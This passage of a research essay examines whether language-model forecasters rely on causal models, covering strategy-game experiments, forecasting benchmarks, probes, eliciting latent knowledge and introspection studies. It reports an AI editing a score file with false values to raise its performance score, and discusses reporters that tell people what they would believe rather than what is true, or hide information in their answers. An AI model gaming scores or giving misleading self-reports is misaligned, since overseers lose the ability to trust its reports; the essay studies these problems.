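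A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one who always predicts no effect scores 0. Suppose a change raises one civilization's score by 10 and lowers a rival's by 4, and a model predicts +25 and −10. The model gets both directions right, but its errors total 21 and the real effects total only 14, so it scores 1 − 21/14 = −0.5.

Most of the models behaved like this. Ten of the 11 predicted the direction of effects better than chance in the main setting, but all 11 had negative Capture scores. The table shows four of the strongest, along with a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that had tools and a manual of the game's rules and regularities. In the first column, 0 means the predictions were no better than extending the current trend. The last column compares a model's response to real changes with its response to placebos, which are changes that should have almost no effect. A score of 0 means the model responded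 equally to both.

| | Ordinary forecasts | Capture | Real changes against placebos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.33 | −0.08 | 0.12 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.37 | −0.25 | −0.05 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.34 | −0.35 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.27 | −0.60 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with manual and tools | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.86 |
| Estimated ceiling | 0.68 | 0.39 | 1.00 |

GLM-5.3 made the best ordinary forecasts of any unaided model, but its predictions of the effects of changes would have been more accurate if it had ignored the changes. Good ordinary forecasts therefore don't show that a model can predict what a change would do. This result is compatible with the gains in Lee and colleagues' first trials, which used only two changes with fairly obvious effects. Li and colleagues also altered subtler things, such as one civilization's attitude to another.

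Li and colleagues conclude that the models overreact to being told about a change. Some of the apparent overreaction may be noise, since a language model can give different numbers when asked the same question twice, and the method would count the difference as a predicted effect. Responses to placebos as large as those to real changes would fit either explanation.

Sol's improvement with the manual and tools is more informative. Its Capture score rose from −0.60 to 0.13 on the same game reports, so it must have been able to use causal rules that it hadn't worked out, or hadn't thought to apply, on its own. In a smaller test, Sol also did better when it wrote a program to simulate the game and ran it 50 times. The program gave Sol an explicit causal model to calculate with.

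Language models are also weak at estimating the size of an effect outside games. *Linear-LLM-SCM* (2026), which tests how well they estimate the strength of causal links, advises against using them for numerical estimates of causal effects in real healthcare.

Neither Freeciv study has yet tested whether models distinguish between an event happening and someone making it happen, the contrast that matters most for event forecasts. Researchers could choose two game events that share a cause, as the election and the economy do, and ask a model how likely the second event is if the first one happens, and how likely it is if somebody makes the first one happen. They could check the first answer against thousands of ordinary games and the second against replays in which they impose the first event. Lee and colleagues define both kinds of forecast, but their first release includes only those about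 imposed changes.

A model that predicts from associations should give the same answer to both questions. One that uses a causal model should answer 48% and 32% to the first and 40% to the second, whichever result the researchers impose. It should also beat a forecast of no effect, and its predictions should barely change in response to placebos. Both should remain true after the researchers change the game's rules in ways that no text describes and show it a few games. The closest equivalent for real events would be to have models predict the results of randomised trials before publication, choosing trials whose results contradict the known correlation.

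## What language models' forecasts of real events rest on

Language models now forecast real events about as well as skilled people, although most are poor at predicting the effects of a change. *FutureEval* (2026), which describes a project by the forecasting website Metaculus to score AI systems, presents forecasting as a test of "world modeling", among other skills. But a system could also forecast well by finding an article that gives away the answer, copying the price on a prediction market, or recalling how similar events turned out.

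### How an AI forecaster works

An AI forecaster usually consists of one or more language models and software that lets them search the web and run calculations. It starts with a question, a deadline and a rule for settling the answer. A model writes search queries, reads the results, writes its reasoning and gives a probability. For example, a model asked whether a government will fall by December might find that 10% of similar governments fell in a comparable period, then raise its forecast to 25% because a coalition partner has threatened to leave.

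According to the Hindustan Times, the developers of some forecasting systems have models from different companies investigate separate parts of a question and debate the answer. Developers can also give a system only the data that existed on some past date, see how well it forecasts later events, and adjust its instructions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* cites a Metaculus estimate that such methods are equivalent to nine months of progress in the underlying models.

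These systems' biggest advantage over people is in research. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, describes how Preseen's system read Amharic election results from Ethiopia's election board and checked Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. The author says a language model can do in half an hour what would take a person a week. People often rely on judgement because a full analysis would take too long, but an AI system can look up historical frequencies for almost every part of a forecast.

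### How accurate the best systems are

In September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth. The Hindustan Times reports that the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, and beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

The Cup is a loose test of skill. Its human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best, and it rewards forecasters for being close to the truth for a long time, so those who answer more questions have an advantage. That advantage can be large. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that in the spring 2026 Cup, a bot based on Claude 4.5 Sonnet ranked 33rd against 1,130 people, but also 33rd against only the 54 who had answered more than three quarters of the questions.

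Metaculus also compares AI systems with professional forecasters on the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.935). Four of the professionals individually beat every bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

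A second comparison comes from ForecastBench, which takes some questions from prediction markets and, as Epoch AI explains, generates others from databases on subjects such as armed conflicts and share prices. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared the leading systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The institute considers its results more consistent with parity than with AI systems being better. It could not reject the hypothesis that one leading entry, from Cassi AI, was as accurate as the superforecasters (p = 0.41). A small real difference could produce the same result, so this doesn't prove that they are equally accurate.

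Good Judgment, a company that provides human forecasts to clients, objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters made their predictions in a single round in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. The company has an interest in the outcome, but it is right that a new round of human forecasts would make the comparison fairer. The institute plans one for autumn 2026.

### How much comes from market prices

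In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 80 cents suggests a probability of about 80%. A system that is given this price and answers 78% could be very accurate with no other information about the event. Its forecast would rest on the traders' reasoning, whatever that was based on.

ForecastBench gives its forecasters the current price for market questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked how many of them improved on it. By August 2026 the benchmark had tested 527 forecasters. Among those with enough settled market questions, 442 would have done better by copying the price, and none reliably beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Good Judgment, in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, suspects that some entrants fetch live prices when they submit. Copying can't explain the systems' accuracy on the database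 questions, which have no price to copy.

Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, measured the effect of prices directly. Their benchmark, Prophet Arena, takes questions from the prediction market Kalshi and gives every model the same news and prices. On 1,367 events, about three quarters of them in sports, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.184 and the market had 0.187, a difference too small to show that either was more accurate. The models tended to beat the market when the outcome was still far off, but the market did better in the last few hours because its prices reflected breaking news faster.

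For 100 of these events, Yang and colleagues also gave the models only the news, only the prices, or neither. On average, the models did best with both and worst with neither. They did almost as well with prices alone as with both, and adding the news mainly made forecast quality more consistent. The news helped more in politics than in sports or entertainment, and for some questions it made the forecast worse.

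Without news or prices, a model has to rely on what it learned in training. Yang and colleagues tested the reliability of this knowledge with questions on 100 events from before the end of the models' training data. The models were most accurate on entertainment and often wrong about politics and the weather. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, correctly identified the song that reached the top of the American charts in July 2023 and the one it replaced, but confused the date in the question with the date of the chart. Such knowledge might support rough estimates of how often things happen, but the researchers leave open how errors in it affect forecasts.

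### Finding the answer in the articles

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how a model uses news. Most of their experiments used Eternis-Forecaster 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model trained specifically to forecast. The model could not search. It received a question, usually with five news articles, and had to write its reasoning, a short answer and the probability that this answer was right. One question was where a rapper charged with a terror offence would have his first court hearing. The correct answer was Westminster Magistrates' Court.

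The 8B model was right 86% to 94% of the time when the articles mentioned the correct answer, and 26% to 33% of the time when they didn't. Its overall accuracy was about 37%, which implies that the articles mentioned the answer for only about one question in eight. The model therefore had to make most of its forecasts without finding the answer there.

Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the model reliably picks the right answer when that answer appears among the possibilities. This is plausible, but they are comparing different questions. Articles are more likely to name the venue of a match when somebody has already announced it, and such questions would be easier even if the articles didn't name the venue. To measure the effect of mentioning the answer, the researchers would have to add it to the articles for some questions, or delete it, and change nothing else.

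### Removing one article and adding a false one

The researchers changed the articles in two other experiments with the 8B model. In the first, they removed one article at a time and compared the model's new stated probability and reasoning with the originals, averaging three runs for each version. This gave 1,303 comparisons from 354 questions.

Removing an article changed the stated probability by more than 5 percentage points in 460 cases. In 107 of these (23%), the written reasoning changed no more than it did between runs with identical articles. Across all comparisons, the size of the probability change correlated only weakly with the change in the reasoning (0.215).

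The 107 cases are evidence that an article can affect a forecast without visibly changing the reasoning, but the true number is uncertain. The researchers measured changes in the reasoning by the overlap of words and characters, which could miss a change to one crucial sentence. Some of the 460 changes in probability may also be due to chance, and we would not expect the reasoning to reflect an article that had no effect. If the stated probability varied between runs with a standard deviation of 6.5 points, chance alone would move the three-run average by more than 5 points in about 35% of comparisons, the same share as the researchers found.

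The stated probability is also the model's confidence in whichever answer it gives. If removing an article makes the model switch from one court to another with the same confidence, the experiment records no change. If its confidence drops from 60% to 50%, this measure alone doesn't show whether it still favours the same court.

In the second experiment, the researchers added one misleading article, written by Claude Sonnet 4, to each of 489 questions. The model accepted the false evidence and openly cited it in 81.2% of the questions. It mentioned the article but rejected it in 14.7%, and accepted it without mentioning it in only 2.5%. This last figure isn't directly comparable to the earlier 23%, which is a share of influential removals rather than of all questions.

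A language model whose forecast relies on a false article may still have a causal model. A person who understands strikes will also forecast one if a newspaper falsely reports that the pay talks have collapsed.

### A better estimate of confidence

The 8B model was overconfident. Its stated confidence averaged about 50%, but its accuracy was 37%. When its stated confidence was 93%, it was right 70% of the time, and at 75%, it was right 44% of the time.

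Sarfati and colleagues trained probes on the model's activations to predict whether its answer would prove correct. They sorted the predictions into ten groups by confidence and averaged the gaps between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight. This calibration error was 0.044 for the best probe and 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. The probe's estimates were closer to actual success rates, but they were no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Probes also had lower calibration errors than stated confidence in two other models, GLM-4.7-Flash (0.054 against 0.287) and GLM-4.5-Air (0.102 against 0.255).

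This comparison gives the probe an advantage, because it learned from thousands of questions with known outcomes how often such answers are right. One could use the same kind of record to correct the model's stated confidence, for instance by replacing 93% with 70%. In a separate experiment with maths problems, the researchers made this kind of correction for a model trained to state its confidence. The corrected numbers were slightly better calibrated than the probe's (0.125 against 0.143).

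Even a perfectly calibrated probe of this kind would estimate only the chance that the answer is right. That estimate might reflect an easy question or agreement among several articles. The probe doesn't test whether the model represents a cause, such as the failure of pay talks, and the researchers did not alter the activations to see what the forecast depends on.

They also call the probe a "lie detector", because its estimate tracked changes in stated confidence better than the written reasoning did. In the 107 cases where the reasoning stayed the same, the probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the stated confidence 78.5% of the time. The change in stated confidence is already visible, so the probe only gives a second indication that the model's confidence rose or fell. It doesn't identify the article or the reason behind the change.

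### Answering before the written reasoning

In another experiment, Sarfati and colleagues used a larger model from the same family, with 32 billion parameters. They inserted an empty block of reasoning after the question, which forced the model to answer immediately, and compared this answer with the one it most often gave after reasoning normally.

The model's immediate answer matched its answer after reasoning on 67% of the test questions, and on 64% and 56% of two other sets. Its confidence was also nearly the same with or without reasoning. Reasoning raised its accuracy on the test questions by only 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, the model corrected it after reasoning 4% of the time and repeated it 72% of the time. In the remaining 24%, it presumably gave a different wrong answer.

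The researchers conclude that the model's forecast is largely fixed before it starts to reason in writing. When the model's probability was concentrated on one immediate answer, they accepted that answer and skipped the reasoning, which cut the generated text by 30% to 47% with no measurable loss of accuracy.

A model's answers can vary from run to run, so the 67% match would be easier to interpret alongside the match between two separate sets of reasoned answers. If those two sets also matched on only about 70% of questions, the written reasoning would be making very little difference. If they matched on 95%, the reasoning would be changing many answers but seldom improving them.

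No equivalent test exists for the 8B model. Probes were able to predict whether its answer would be right from its activations at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning. But they might have done this by detecting easy questions, which would be possible even if the model had not yet chosen an answer.

### Asking for a causal graph

In *WORLDREASONER*, Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models forecast better when asked to work out the causes first, as one might expect if they forecast from patterns. They gave six models up to 120 questions about events that had already happened. They dated each forecast halfway between the question's opening and its resolution, and hid all articles published after that date. They also excluded questions that had opened before the end of a model's training data, because the model might remember the outcome. Excluding them lowered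 GPT-5.4's accuracy without search from 69.2% to 52.7%.

In some conditions, the model had to build a causal graph of dated events before it gave its forecast.

| What the model could use | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Its own knowledge | 58.7% |
| Its own knowledge and a causal graph it built | 56.6% |
| Search | 68.8% |
| Search and a causal graph | 64.4% |
| Search and a causal graph, one day before the resolution | 74.7% |
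| Live web access | 88.8% |

Search improved accuracy by 10 points. The choice of search tool may matter much less, since *FutureEval Spring Results* found no clear difference between eleven bots that used the same model with different search setups. The live web may contain reports of the outcome, so the 88.8% is not a fair measure of forecasting.

Building a graph did not help, with or without search. The apparent losses of 2.1 and 4.4 points may be partly due to chance. With 525 forecasts in each condition, two independent sets made with equal skill would typically differ by about 3 points. The result also does not mean that the language models lack causal models. One that already uses a causal model internally might gain nothing from writing it down, and another might draw a sensible graph and then not use it. Chi and colleagues suggest that language models do poorly at the last step,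 weighing conflicting causes and turning them into a probability.

### Why the reference graphs are not the true causes

Chi and colleagues also scored the models' graphs against reference graphs made after the events. For each reference graph, a language-model agent collects articles about what happened and writes a causal explanation of the outcome. A second agent turns the explanation into dated events joined by arrows, and gives each arrow a strength, a confidence level and a type, such as "causes" or "prevents". It also rates each event's impact, meaning how strongly it pushed the outcome one way or the other. The five events with the highest product of impact and confidence become the key events that a forecaster's graph should contain.

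The models' graphs contained 9.8% of these key events on average with search and 4.9% without it. The scoring is strict, because an event must match in wording and fall within seven days of the reference date. Some key events may also have happened after the forecast date, so the model would have had to predict them. Correct forecasts had slightly better graphs than incorrect ones (10.8% against 8.0%) and drew on more relevant sources (62.6% against 48.0%).

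The reference graphs are explanations written by a language model that knows the outcome. Each graph must have more than ten events and a causal chain at least three steps long. If it falls short, the agent adds intermediate causes and tries again, so some of the detail may exist only to meet these requirements. Human reviewers checked 492 events, accepted 336, and rejected 113 for factual errors, including 26 they could not verify as described. They did not check every arrow between events or every estimate of impact.

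Chi and colleagues don't treat the graphs as causal ground truth. As an outside check, they compared the graphs with prediction-market prices, and the overall direction agreed for 75.3% of 81 questions. But traders read the same news as the agent that built the graph, so both could mistake a symptom for a cause. Nobody can establish that an event contributed to the outcome without knowing what would have happened otherwise. A high score therefore means that a forecaster's account resembles a plausible explanation written after the event.

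### A causal model or patterns?

When a forecast is fixed before the written reasoning begins, the network has already processed the whole question and all the articles, layer by layer. By then, it could have forecast an election either by representing the state of the economy and working out its effect on voters, or by matching the situation to thousands of similar elections in its training data.

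Removing articles also doesn't show whether a forecast rests on a causal model or a pattern-based representation, because both need information about the case. If removing an article about failed pay talks changes a forecast, the network may have used the talks as a cause of the strike, or the article may have made the situation look more like other strikes. The change could also be due to other information in the article.

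Systems that search and calculate over many steps may work differently from Sarfati and colleagues' models, which only read what they are given. Such a system could change its forecast as it finds new documents, or it might form an opinion at the start and then look for support. Researchers could test this by requiring a forecast before the search, after each document and after each calculation. If the early forecasts match the final one, the searching and calculating mostly confirmed what the system already predicted.

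Part of the causal model may also be in a program that the system writes, as when GPT-5.6 Sol simulated the strategy game. Researchers could change one rule in such a program and see whether the forecast changes to match, without looking at any activations.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies changes a network's internal representation of a cause and then checks whether its forecast shifts as a causal model implies. A suitable forecasting question for this test would involve at least one causal rule that everybody knows. Suppose a port union can strike only if its members vote for it. The chance of a strike is 70% if they do and pay talks fail, and close to zero otherwise. Shipping firms often divert cargo when they fear a strike, but the diversions don't cause one.

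Researchers would first look for the activations that represent the state of the talks, using stories about railways and schools, then replace them in stories about ports. On a causal account, changing "failed" to "agreed" should have these effects:

- If the members voted to strike, the forecast should fall from 70% to nearly zero.
- If they voted against it, the forecast should stay near zero, because no strike was possible anyway.

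Next, the researchers would change the network's representation of the cargo diversions while leaving its representations of the talks and the vote unchanged. The forecast should stay the same, because the diversions add no information once the talks and the vote are known. If it changes, the network is treating a common feature of strike stories as if it mattered in itself. A network with a purely pattern-based representation might fail an earlier step, because it might have no representation of the talks that works the same way for railways, schools and ports.

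The experiment should include immediate answers and answers given after reasoning. If a change affects only the immediate answer, the model may have reread the article while reasoning and restored its original representation of the state of the talks. The researchers would then have to keep the change in place while the model writes.

Nobody knows the full causal structure of most real events, so researchers may test for the wrong causal model. This risk is smaller for questions with fixed legal or institutional rules, and it nearly disappears in games whose rules the researchers control. Limited access to models is another obstacle. Sarfati and colleagues could read their models' activations, but many of the best forecasting systems rely on commercial models whose activations only their owners can inspect.

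## Whether an AI can say what its forecast rests on

Most people who use a forecasting system can't inspect its activations, but they can ask for its reasons. A system that forecasts a 70% chance of a port strike might answer that the pay talks failed. It could have produced this answer by describing its internal state, or by writing what a sensible person would say after reading the same articles. If the forecast did rest on the talks, both methods give the same answer.

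In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how researchers could train a network to report its latent knowledge in cases where nobody can check the answers. Latent knowledge is information in the network's internal state that its ordinary output doesn't reveal.

### The diamond and the camera

In their example, an AI system controls the machinery of a vault that protects a diamond, and a camera films the room. The system includes a *predictor*, a network that receives the first part of a video and a plan of action and predicts the rest of the video. The system searches for a plan whose predicted video looks good to people.

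A plan too complicated for a person to follow might let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted video would still appear to show the diamond. Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor couldn't predict that video correctly unless its internal state reflected the tampering.

To get this information out, researchers could add a *reporter*, a second output that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They would train it on simple cases, where people can tell what happened, and hope that it also answers correctly in complicated ones.

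Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor uses a Bayes net, a graph of variables with probabilities for how each depends on others, like the graph of pressure, needle and storm. The people who label the training cases reason with a Bayes net of their own. Training could produce either of two reporters. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into the human ones and answers from those. A *human simulator* uses only the video and the plan to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

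Let $z$ be the predictor's internal state and $v(z)$ the video and plan. If $t$ translates the predictor's variables into human ones, $h$ is the conclusion a person draws from the video and plan, and $A$ reads off the answer, then

$$\text{translator: } A(t(z)) \qquad\qquad \text{simulator: } A(h(v(z)))$$

The simulator gives the same answer for any two states that look the same to a person, even if the diamond is safe in only one of them.

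| What happens | True answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays on the pedestal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind an obviously fake picture | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a perfect picture | No | No | Yes |

People can label only the first three cases reliably, and both reporters get those right. Labelling errors favour the simulator. Suppose the labellers get ten of 1,000 training cases wrong because the picture looks good. The simulator then matches all 1,000 labels, while the translator matches only 990.

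Explanations of forecasts raise the same problem. If people rate explanations by how well they fit the articles, a model gets the best ratings by writing what the raters find convincing, even if its forecast rests on something else.

### When the predictor uses different variables

A translator needs a rule for converting the predictor's variables into human ones. A person might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in the robber's bag" and "out of the country". The predictor might instead have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The translator can still use a simple rule, which is to find the point that contains the diamond and see which of the person's options covers it.

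Other rules could be much more complicated. If a predictor tracks individual bacteria and a person thinks only in terms of "ill" and "well", a translation has to discard most of the detail, including some that might have changed the person's mind. Christiano and colleagues call the search for the right rule *ontology identification*. An ontology is the set of things and properties a model uses to describe the world. A complicated rule may also make training more likely to produce a simulator, because imitating a person's reasoning could be simpler than translating.

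A pattern-based predictor makes the problem harder still, because it may have no part that represents the cause a person asks about. Suppose a strike forecast comes from the overall resemblance between today's articles and stories about earlier strikes. The talks, the union's tone and the diverted cargo all add to the resemblance, but the network doesn't represent any of them separately. If somebody asks whether the forecast rests on the talks, a translator would have no separate representation of the talks to translate. A truthful answer would describe the resemblance, and perhaps how much the predicted chance of a strike would fall without the article about the talks. But a reporter that has learned to answer in terms of causes will probably name a cause anyway.

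The argument that the predictor must represent the theft is also weaker if the predictor is pattern-based. It might have learned that certain kinds of plans precede a still image of a diamond, without representing that anything is blocking the camera. It would then predict the right video but have no representation of the theft to elicit.

Christiano and colleagues accept that real predictors probably mix heuristics, correlations and several kinds of model. But they argue that such predictors are still likely to use something like a Bayes net some of the time, so a good method must at least handle that case. They also doubt that a messier predictor would make it easier to train an honest reporter.

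### Proposals and counterexamples

More cameras would help, but a sophisticated enough plan might fool them all. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works even in the worst case, so they reject a proposal if they can describe a plausible situation in which it fails. In early 2022 their organisation, the Alignment Research Center, offered prizes for new proposals and received 197. *ELK prize results* describes the main ideas and gives counterexamples.

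Several entrants started from the fact that a translator can give different answers for two states that look alike to a person. Researchers could therefore reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's state. However, a reporter could use the state as a source of randomness to choose among the situations that fit the video, so its answers would vary without revealing what had happened.

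Random answers should be of little use to another AI system, so one proposal is to reward the reporter when a second network can use its answers, for instance to guess the predictor's activations. But the reporter could encode that information in the wording of its answers. If researchers allowed only one-word answers, it could still encode the information in its answers to questions that the video doesn't settle, including whether anyone has tampered with the camera.

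Another proposal is to penalise sudden jumps in answers between cases with similar activations. Suppose a thief raises a screen showing a film of the diamond, and does it twice as fast on each attempt. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames of the video, so the camera misses it. A simulator would answer that the diamond is gone on the first nine attempts and safe on the tenth, whereas a translator's answers would hardly change. But a predictor might store its information as sentences, and adding "not" to a sentence is a small change that reverses its meaning. An accurate translator's answers would then have to jump too.

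A translator might need only the activations about the diamond, while a simulator needs enough to reconstruct the video. Penalising reporters for using many activations should then favour the translator. The penalty backfires when a few activations are enough to show what a person will believe but not what is true. A similar proposal compresses the predictor's state until the reporter can answer questions but can't reconstruct the video. The compressing network could compute what a person would believe and output only that, although the Alignment Research Center isn't sure that this is computationally feasible.

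One prize-winning proposal resembles interchange interventions. Researchers make the smallest change to the predictor's state that changes the reporter's answer, for example to "the diamond is gone." They recompute everything that depends on the changed part, then ask the reporter other questions. The Center says this makes most sense if the predictor is literally a Bayes net. A pattern-based predictor may have no separate part to change.

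These counterexamples show that the proposals aren't guaranteed to work. They don't show that ordinary training produces simulators, and Christiano and colleagues say only that it isn't obvious which reporter training would find. Experiments give some evidence about how language models' self-reports work.

### How a model explained 36 + 59

In Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model added 36 and 59 along two paths. One gave a rough sum near 92, the other gave a final digit of 5, and the model combined them to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the answer in that conversation too and found the same two paths, so the model hadn't switched to the schoolbook method. They suggest that it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned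 to add through a different process. The explanation is what a human simulator would give. It is partly right, because the model does combine the 6 and the 9 in a separate step, but it leaves out the rough estimate.

In another case from the same study, the model's stated reason did match its computation. The researchers described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in her upper abdomen, and asked which other symptom a doctor should check for. The model suggested disturbed vision and explained that the case looked like preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt hadn't mentioned preeclampsia, but the researchers found features for it in the model's activations. When they suppressed these features, the model suggested loss of appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder problem.

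Preeclampsia did affect the model's first suggestion, but a doctor would have named it too, so a simulator would have given the same explanation. The arithmetic case is better evidence about self-report because the usual human explanation was wrong there.

### Which internal states a model can report

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the internal representations that a model can put into words. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory in neuroscience that the brain makes a small part of its information widely available for speech and reasoning.

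Their method, the *Jacobian lens* or J-lens, measures how a small change in the activations at one layer affects what the model is likely to write, now or later. They average this effect over 1,000 texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

$h_{\ell,t}$ is the activations at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is those at the last layer, at the same token or a later one. Multiplying $h_{\ell,t}$ by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words. The averaging picks out what the activations generally dispose the model to say, not just what it is about to write in one text.

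Each word has its own direction in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues use *J-space* to mean what a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, can represent at once. J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the activations.

In one test, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it. It chose soccer. When they replaced the "soccer" direction with an equal amount of the "rugby" direction, it answered "rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time.

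This alone is not very surprising, since the researchers had chosen the directions for their effect on words. They therefore built a second representation of each item from the model's activations when it was asked about that item, and split this representation into the part inside the J-space and the remainder. The J-space part contained only 6% to 7% of the variation. Swapping it succeeded 59% of the time, while swapping the remainder with equal strength succeeded only 5% of the time. When the researchers swapped the remainder and also kept the J-space fixed, the success rate fell to zero.

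They then tested introspection more directly. They told the model that somebody might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked what it detected. When they added the direction for "lightning" while the model read the question, it reported lightning. It named the added concept in most trials. Adding the part of a concept outside the J-space produced few correct reports, even at several times the strength.

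Naming a concept in this test doesn't show that the model can detect an implant. Without an added direction, when the researchers began the model's answer with a claim to have detected a thought, the most likely next word was "elephant". That word was already prominent in the J-lens while the model read the question, so the model was naming something in its activations that nobody had implanted.

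The J-space also affects reasoning that the model doesn't write down. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Sonnet 4.5 represented "spider" before answering 8. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant", it answered 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, swaps changed the answer as predicted 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. This is good evidence that some self-reports draw on representations that the model also uses to reach its answers.

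### Information a model uses but does not report

Other tasks use information that the swaps don't reach. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues showed the model passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When they asked for the language, it answered "French", and when they asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

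A similar result came from text with lines of a fixed width. The model can continue such text and break the line in about the right place, which requires some information about line length. While it did this, no numbers appeared near the top of the J-lens. When the researchers asked for the length, numbers appeared and the model answered "46". A swap that turned counts in the forties into counts in the sixties changed this answer to "65", but the same swap did not change where the model broke the line.

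A self-report can therefore be true without describing what produced the behaviour. The line did have 46 characters, but the number the model reported came from a representation that it hadn't used to break the line. Similarly, asking why a strike is likely might bring "talks" into the J-space, even if the forecast came from a pattern that the model can't put into words.

Finding a cause in the J-space also wouldn't show how the model uses it. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the lens gives a list of separate words and can't show how the model relates them. A list containing "talks", "cargo" and "strike" doesn't show whether the model treats the diverted cargo as a cause of the strike or as a sign that firms expect one. The lens also has trouble with concepts that need more than one token, which could include many that matter in politics and economics.

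A model also doesn't always write what it could put into words. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the same research, describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score. The model edited the score file instead. The lens showed the word "manipulation" as the model typed the false values.

These experiments used Anthropic's models. The company has released the code, and *J-Space*, an article on the website Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an openly available model. Gurnee and colleagues don't know how the J-space changes with model size, or how to predict which tasks will use it.

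### Training a model to explain itself

Human labels can't distinguish a translator from a simulator in cases that fool people, but interventions can provide labels that don't depend on what people believe. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained language models to describe what internal features represent, how activations affect one another and the output, and which parts of the input influence an answer. They used the results of existing interpretability methods as the correct answers.

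After training on tens of thousands of examples, the models could explain some new cases. Training a model to explain itself generally worked better than training a different model to explain it, even when the other model was much more capable. A model that only guessed a plausible explanation from the input should not have this advantage, so Li and colleagues attribute part of the success to the model's access to its own internals. But the explanations can only be as good as the methods that supplied the training answers, because if those methods misidentify a feature, the model learns to repeat the mistake.

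Researchers can also judge an explanation by whether it helps predict what the model will do next. Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, set two such problems about models that write out their reasoning: how likely a model is to repeat its answer when run again, and how much less often it gives that answer when part of the question is removed. They found the correct values by running the model ten times on each version of a question.

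They then trained a copy of the model to predict these values from a single piece of its written reasoning. On three sets of problems, the trained copies predicted the values better than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same reasoning as ordinary text. The copies had the advantage of having learned from many examples how this particular model behaves. Still, the result shows that a capable reader misses some of the information in the written reasoning about what the answer depends on.

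Levy and colleagues found that the predictor worked well only if it started from the weights of the model it was predicting. This fits the finding that a model explains itself better than other models explain it. But these predictors output only numbers, so they don't show that a model can put the basis of its answer into words.

### Telling a translation from a plausible story

In the strike experiment proposed earlier, researchers could also ask the system for its reasons before and after they change its representation of the talks to "agreed". If the forecast falls and the system now cites an agreement, the forecast and the explanation probably depend on the same representation. If only the explanation changes, it comes from something the forecast doesn't use, like the reported line length.

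This test isn't enough, because the change may also affect how the system reads the articles. A simulator inside the same network would then find an agreement in them and write a plausible story about it. Researchers would do better to change which information the forecast depends on.

For example, researchers could train two copies of a model on cases from invented countries. In the first copy's cases, strikes follow failed talks, whether or not cargo is diverted, while in the second copy's, strikes follow diverted cargo, whether or not talks fail. Neither copy would see any explanation of the strikes. The researchers would then give both copies the same articles, which mention failed talks and diverted cargo, and use interventions to check that the first copy's forecast depends on the talks and the second's on the cargo.

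| | Copy that uses the talks | Copy that uses the cargo |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast from the articles | 70% | 70% |
| Forecast after changing the talks to "agreed" | Near zero | 70% |
| Forecast after removing the cargo diversions | 70% | Near zero |
| Reason given by a translator | Failed talks | Diverted cargo |
| Reason given by a plausible story | Failed talks | Failed talks |

Both copies read the same articles and make the same forecasts, so an explanation based only on these should be the same for both. If each copy names what its own forecast uses, including in countries and disputes unlike those in its training, it must have some information about how it makes forecasts. That information might still come from remembering the training cases. To check, the researchers could show the cases and forecasts to another model and ask it to explain them. If that model does equally well, the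 copies' explanations don't require access to their internal states.

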